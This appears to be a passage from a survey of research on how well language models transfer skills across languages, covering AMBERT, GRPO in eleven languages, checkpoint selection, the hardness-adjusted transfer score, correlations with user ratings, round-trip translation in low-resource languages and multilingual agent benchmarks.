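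Larger units also did badly in both Chinese and English when the system had to mark an exact span. On CMRC 2018, the exact-match score fell from 71.5 to 41.3, probably because the program that divides Chinese text into words made mistakes. On SQuAD 1.1's development set, it fell from 83.8 to 67.4.

Zhang and colleagues report that AMBERT helped more in Chinese than in English. When they split sentences into large units, about half of the Chinese units were words of more than one character, but only 13% of the English units were phrases. They suggest that reading an English text in both small and large units therefore adds little, because the two versions are nearly the same.

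How much more AMBERT helped in Chinese than in English depends on the comparison. Against the BERT with small units, it gained 2.8 points on Chinese classification and 1.1 on GLUE. Zhang and colleagues also compared it with the better BERT on each task. On those development scores, the average gain was 1.9 points in Chinese and 1.7 in English, a difference too small to mean much without repeated training runs.

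### One reinforcement-learning method in eleven languages

Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards and also produced the gains in the 2025 mathematics experiment. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which trains a model to favour answers with above-average rewards.

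Researchers trained nine models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, separately in each of 11 languages. A program generated puzzles in areas such as arithmetic, logic and geometry. It made a type of puzzle harder once the model got more than 70% of recent attempts right, so a model that was weak in Swahili would stay on easier Swahili puzzles for longer. A correct answer earned one point, plus half a point for the right format and another half for reasoning in English.

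The table shows the average gain over the untrained models, in percentage points, for six of the languages. "New puzzles" are puzzle types the models were not trained on.

| Tested in | Familiar puzzles, trained in the same language | Familiar puzzles, trained in English | New puzzles, trained in the same language | New puzzles, trained in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 25.9 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
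| French | 25.6 | 21.8 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Russian | 26.9 | 21.1 | 11.3 | 9.0 |
| Bengali | 30.7 | 22.7 | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 18.9 | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 17.3 | 7.4 | 5.9 |

The first and third columns of gains show how well the method transfers across languages. GRPO helped in all 11 languages, by 26 to 32 points on familiar puzzles and 7 to 11 on new ones. The other two columns show how much English training helped in each language. On familiar puzzles, English training improved Swahili scores about half as much as Swahili training did, so Swahili examples were still useful.

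Average gains hid some large losses. Three of the models, the post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, could already solve difficult mathematics problems, but after GRPO their accuracy on such problems fell by an average of 12 to 16 points in the language of training and 14 to 21 points in the others. Training on English puzzles mostly avoided the loss. Training these models on Swahili or Telugu puzzles also badly reduced their performance on puzzles with a lot of English text, although performance in the training language held up.

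A lab that tested GRPO only in English would therefore have seen the benefit and missed most of the damage. Dobler and colleagues did not tune the settings for each language, so careful tuning might reduce the losses. They also ran each setting only once, so another run could change the small differences between languages, but the gains on familiar puzzles are much too large and consistent to be explained by variation between runs.

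Making models reason in the user's language lowered their scores relatively little. Models rewarded for reasoning in English scored 1.3 to 4.1 points higher, on average, than those rewarded for reasoning in the language of the puzzle. The difference was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, German, Chinese or Japanese.

### Choosing a version by its English score

The correlation between scores also matters while a team is still building a model. During fine-tuning, the training program saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. *Model Selection for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2020) describes the standard practice for cross-lingual tests as keeping the checkpoint with the best English development score. This makes sense only if checkpoints that score better in English also tend to score better in the other language.

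Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Use English Dev*, found that better English scores often do not come with better scores in other languages. They fine-tuned mBERT ten times on English examples from MLDoc, a test of sorting news stories by topic. The chosen checkpoints had English development scores between 96.8 and 97.7, but their French scores ranged from 63.4 to 78.4. Four published papers that used the same model and dataset reported English scores within one point of each other, but Japanese scores between 56.5 and 73.2.

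Keung and colleagues examined the rule directly by drawing pairs of checkpoints whose test scores in a given language differed by at least half a point. They counted how often the checkpoint with the better test score also had the better development score. The two scores would agree half the time by chance. The table shows some of the results for XNLI.

| Test language | Agreement with English development score | Agreement with development score in the same language |
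|---|---|---|
| French | 88% | 87% |
| Spanish | 76% | 78% |
| Chinese | 70% | 93% |
| Swahili | 44% | 87% |
| Vietnamese | 42% | 93% |
| Turkish | 35% | 85% |

English development data worked as well as French data for choosing a model for French, but it did worse than chance for Swahili, Vietnamese and Turkish. Keung and colleagues suggest that as fine-tuning on English continues, the model loses some of what it learned about other languages in pre-training, a loss that the English score cannot measure.

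Choosing a checkpoint by its English scores lowered results more in some languages than in others. In Vietnamese, the best of the ten runs scored 71.3 with the checkpoint chosen in English and 71.4 with one chosen in Vietnamese, so the poor agreement hardly mattered there. In Thai, the corresponding scores were 55.3 and 57.3. The loss can be larger when a model has to write text. *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?* (2023) reports that choosing by English scores lowered results by an average of 3.2 points on summaries and 4.9 on completing stories, measured by overlap with reference texts.

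Keung and colleagues recommend also reporting the score of the checkpoint that does best on development data in the target language. This score is an upper bound, because a team without labelled data in that language could not identify that checkpoint. But it varies less from run to run, which makes methods easier to compare.

### Twenty models on three tests

The checkpoints in that experiment had almost identical English scores. When the differences in English are large, they predict scores elsewhere very well. Bajpai and colleagues tested 20 models and model settings, from Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to Claude Opus 4.7, on three benchmarks:

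- **MGSMv2**, the corrected school mathematics test, in English and ten other languages.
- **MMLU-ProX-Lite**, 588 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, in English and 28 other languages, including Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu.
- **ECLeKTic**, questions about facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. One asks, in German, in which country AFN Bremerhaven was located. Models must answer without searching the web, in the article's language (the source language) and in 11 others.

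When each model's average accuracy in the other languages is plotted against its accuracy in English, or in the source language for ECLeKTic, the points for each benchmark fall close to a straight line. The line accounts for more than 94% of the variation between models (R² above 0.94). The same pattern held in the individual languages checked, but in mathematics problems in Swahili, Telugu and Bengali, some newer models departed from the line that the older ones followed.

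This correlation makes two common measures of cross-lingual transfer hard to interpret. A model's accuracy in other languages may rise only because the model has become better in English. The gap between English and the other languages can widen even as the model improves.

Suppose two models transfer equally well, each keeping 80% of its English accuracy in other languages. If one gets 20% of the questions right in English and the other gets 80%, they will score 16% and 64% in other languages. The stronger model will seem to transfer far better if we compare those scores, but far worse if we compare the drop from English, which is 4 points for the weaker model and 16 for the stronger.

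### Deriving the hardness-adjusted transfer score

Bajpai and colleagues propose a measure that does not depend on how many questions a model finds easy in English. They put each question to a model ten times in each language. Let *S* be the share of correct answers in English and *T* the average share in the other languages. Let *p*(*s*) describe how the questions are distributed over the values of *S*, and write E[*T* | *S* = *s*] for the average *T* among questions with *S* = *s*. Both common measures can then be written as averages over questions:

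Accuracy in other languages = ∫ E[*T* | *S* = *s*] × *p*(*s*) d*s*

Gap = ∫ (*s* − E[*T* | *S* = *s*]) × *p*(*s*) d*s*

The integrals run from 0 to 1. In both formulas, *p*(*s*) changes when a model gets better at English, even if E[*T* | *S* = *s*] stays the same. The hardness-adjusted transfer (HAT) score therefore drops *p*(*s*) and gives every level of English success the same weight:

HAT score = 2 × ∫ E[*T* | *S* = *s*] d*s*

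With perfect transfer, E[*T* | *S* = *s*] equals *s*, and the integral of *s* from 0 to 1 is one half, so multiplying by 2 makes the perfect score 1.

There are usually too few questions to estimate E[*T* | *S* = *s*] separately at every level, so the researchers fit a straight line through zero, *T* = *m* × *S*. The HAT score is then 2 × ∫ *ms* d*s*, which equals *m*, the slope of the line. Minimising the squared errors over all questions gives

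*m* = Σ *s*ᵢ*t*ᵢ / Σ *s*ᵢ²

For example, suppose a model answers three questions correctly in 100%, 50% and 0% of its English attempts, and in 80%, 50% and 10% of its attempts in other languages. The top of the fraction is 0.8 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.05 and the bottom is 1 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.25, so the score is 0.84. The third question has no effect because the model never answers it correctly in English, so there is no English ability to transfer.

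On ECLeKTic, the larger of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models answered 25.4% of questions correctly outside the source language, and the smaller one answered 18.0%. Their HAT scores, multiplied by 100, were 82.2 and 80.1, with overlapping margins of error. The larger model had more factual knowledge, but there is no clear evidence that it was better at transferring that knowledge to other languages.

### The four sizes of Gemma 3

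Google's Gemma 3 models show how the gap can mislead. The table gives their results on MMLU-ProX-Lite.

| Parameters | English | Other languages | Gap | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 16.9 | 14.2 | 2.7 | 58.4 |
| 4 billion | 28.2 | 24.6 | 3.6 | 67.5 |
| 12 billion | 41.9 | 34.9 | 7.0 | 71.6 |
| 27 billion | 45.8 | 39.4 | 6.4 | 77.2 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the gap grew from 2.7 to 6.4 points, which looks like worse transfer, but the HAT score rose from 58.4 to 77.2, which indicates better transfer.

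A simpler calculation supports the HAT score. The sample question in the paper has ten options, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time in any language. The smallest model scored 6.9 points above that level in English and 4.2 points above it in other languages, so it kept 61% of its English advantage over guessing. The largest model scored 35.8 and 29.4 points above it, so it kept 82%. The smallest model's gap between English and other languages is small mainly because it could answer few questions in any language.

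The HAT score depends on the straight line fitting reasonably well. On MGSMv2 the fit is often poor (the median R² across models was only 0.47), because strong models answer almost every English question correctly, which leaves little variation to fit. Allowing the line to start above or below zero also changed the ranking of models considerably on MGSMv2, but hardly at all on the other two tests. With only ten attempts per question, the success rates are noisy, but varying the number of attempts from 5 to 20 changed one Gemma model's score by at most 3 points.

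### Changes over time

To see whether transfer has improved, Bajpai and colleagues divided the models by whether their training data ends before or after January 2025. They fitted one line to the older models and another to the newer ones, and let a program move newer models to the older line if that reduced the errors. The median HAT score on mathematics was 0.90 for the older group and 0.97 for the newer one, and on MMLU-ProX-Lite the medians were 0.75 and 0.93. They found no such separation between the groups on ECLeKTic.

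Moving models between the lines exaggerates the change on MMLU-ProX-Lite. The program put Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the newest models, in the older group, so the newer group contains mainly models that transferred well. In an appendix, Bajpai and colleagues divide the models strictly by date, and the score on MMLU-ProX-Lite rises from 0.73 to 0.88, a smaller but still large improvement. On ECLeKTic it rises from 0.65 to 0.75, with margins of error that do not overlap, so factual recall may have improved too.

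The groups also differ in more than date. The eight older models are all open and most are small, while the newer ones include large commercial systems. Comparing Gemma 3 27B with its successor of similar size, Gemma 4 31B, avoids most of this problem. The HAT score rose from 77.2 to 84.7 on MMLU-ProX-Lite and from 63.8 to 68.6 on ECLeKTic, although the margins of error on ECLeKTic overlap.

Bajpai and colleagues add that contamination could produce the same pattern. If newer models had learned the test questions in several languages, they would score almost equally well in all of them without being better at transfer. The HAT score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

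Letting a model reason before answering also helped. Gemini 2.5 Flash's HAT score on ECLeKTic rose from 60.4 without reasoning to 81.7 with it. Models still transferred facts less well between languages with different scripts, with an average ECLeKTic score across all models of 61.7, compared with 79.1 between languages that share a script. Script made almost no difference on the other two tests.

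### Multilingual tests and users' preferences

High accuracy on translated mathematics may not mean that people like a model's answers in their language. Skorobogat and colleagues compared test scores with ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They tested three large open models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B), each with and without reasoning, and counted these as six models.

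They also proposed their own test, round-trip translation. A model translates an English text into another language and back, and a second model checks the result for differences in meaning from the original. The translation loses 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major error and 25 for each critical error. It passes if its score is at least 80.

| Test | Compared with | Rank correlation |
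|---|---|---|
| Translated competition mathematics | English competition mathematics | 0.94 |
| INCLUDE, local exam questions | MMLU-Pro, English exam questions | 0.83 |
| Translated competition mathematics | Users' ratings | −0.09 |
| INCLUDE, local exam questions | Users' ratings | −0.26 |
| Round-trip translation | Users' ratings | 0.94 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the models in the same order. With *n* models, and a difference of *d* between a model's two ranks, the formula is

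ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

For six models, a rank correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only by a swap between one pair of neighbours. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of a match at least this close would be 6 in 720. That calculation treats the six models as independent, but they are three pairs of closely related models, so the evidence is weaker than the calculation suggests.

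The negative correlations are even weaker evidence. If two rankings of six were unrelated, a correlation of −0.26 or lower would still occur about one time in three. INCLUDE failed to predict users' preferences among these six, but the results do not show that it misleads people about what users like.

Part of the reason is that reasoning greatly raised scores on mathematics and exam questions, but users often liked the answers no better. All three pairs contribute to this pattern, so it does not depend on small differences in rank.

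### Why the two studies can both be right

Bajpai and colleagues found that English scores predict scores in other languages, and Skorobogat and colleagues found that multilingual scores don't predict users' preferences. In both studies, scores on multilingual tests closely follow scores on English tests of the same skill. But users' ratings also depend on how well a model writes in their language, and a mathematics score is weak evidence of that.

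The correlation between English scores and other scores also depends on how widely the models differ in ability. Bajpai and colleagues' models scored between 17% and 83% in English on MMLU-ProX-Lite, and over such a wide range almost any two tests of ability would correlate. Skorobogat and colleagues chose models of similar strength to avoid this effect.

In Bajpai and colleagues' results table, how closely English scores match scores in other languages depends on the range of models compared. For the ten models with the best English scores on MMLU-ProX-Lite, R² works out at about 0.85. For the best five it is only about 0.36, though a figure from five models is very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash in English (82.5 to 80.7) but lower in other languages (76.7 to 82.1). English scores are enough to rule out weak models, but a buyer choosing between two strong ones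 needs results in the language they will use.

Neither correlation is strong evidence about languages with little text. Skorobogat and colleagues took users' ratings from Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. Nobody has shown whether round-trip translation predicts preferences equally well in Amharic or Quechua. The MMLU-ProX-Lite average includes Wolof, but a poor result in one of its 28 languages barely changes it.

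### Languages with little text

English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), while many languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have comparatively few. In a test of 101 languages, Chen and Jumelet found that even basic grammar is still difficult for open models in the least-resourced languages.

A harder version of round-trip translation shows the same divide. Skorobogat and colleagues had models translate 200 texts through four languages in turn and back into English. One African chain runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and a South American one through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The table shows the percentage of translations that passed.

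| Model | Well-resourced chains | Medium-resourced chains | African and South American chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0 | 81.3 | 32.0 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8 | 80.0 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 81.3 | 57.7 | 1.0 |

GLM-5 and Gemma 4 perform almost equally on the well-resourced chains, but Gemma passes far more often on the African and South American ones. DeepSeek's model is useful on the first set of chains but fails almost completely on the last.

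These pass rates understate the quality of each single translation, because a chain contains five translations and an error in any of them can spoil the result. If each step succeeded independently 90% of the time, only 59% of the chains would pass, which is about Gemini's rate. It is also unclear from a failed chain which language caused the failure. On the other hand, a round trip can miss faults such as awkward phrasing or the wrong level of formality, because they may disappear when the text returns to English.

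Models do much better in some African languages than in others. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested older models, including Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1. All of them did better in English than in African languages on average, and Wolof was among their weakest languages. But Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translating into African languages was much harder than tasks that only required understanding.

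### Agent tasks

Bajpai and colleagues expect larger gaps on tasks with many steps, where small misunderstandings can add up. An agent is a model that carries out such tasks with software tools, for example by looking up and changing a customer's order. Two studies from 2026 support their expectation.

*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) adapts an English test of customer-service agents to Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's rules and changes records in a database. The researchers translated different parts of the task to find which caused trouble, and tested GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2.5.

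| What is in the local language | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% |
| The conversation | 61% |
| The descriptions of the tools | 55% |
| The conversation, tools, rules and database | 51% |

Changing only the language of the conversation made almost no difference. With everything translated, the success rate was 58% in Chinese and 45% in Thai. A company that tests an agent on Thai conversations with English records could therefore conclude that it works well in Thai, although it might do much worse with Thai records. The third row covers only two of the three models, so the differences between rows are approximate.

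English results also did not predict where a model would do worst in translation. Of the three kinds of business, retail was Qwen3-235B's best in English, with 59% success, and its worst in the fully translated version, with 25%. The English results did identify the best of the three models overall, Kimi-K2.5, which had the highest success rate in both versions.

Translation errors could explain part of the decline, but native speakers who reviewed 167 to 254 items in each language found at most two major errors per language. The researchers also examined 16 tasks that some model solved in English but none solved in another language, and found that most of the failures came from agents leaving out steps. However, a language model played the customer, and it may have been less helpful in Thai.

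*BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) covered more languages, with 699 agent tasks in each of 23 languages, from English and Chinese to Lao, Khmer and Telugu. All five models tested succeeded less often, on average, in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. No model was best at every kind of task. In a sample of failures, mistakes in tool use and step order made up a larger share in Thai and Tamil than in English and Chinese.

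Translation quality may again contribute. On a scale from 1 to 5, human experts gave the translations in the well-resourced languages an average of 4.28, and a language model gave those in the least-resourced languages an average of 3.91. Even that difference is uncertain, because the two groups were rated differently.

The agents sometimes switched out of the user's language, and in a sample of sessions where this happened, 91% of the switches were to English. On one group of tasks, agents processed 1.7 to 2.1 times as many input tokens in the least-resourced languages as in English, although the conversations had about the same number of turns. Providers usually charge by the token, so a customer in Laos could pay about twice as much for the input on a task that the agent is less likely to complete.
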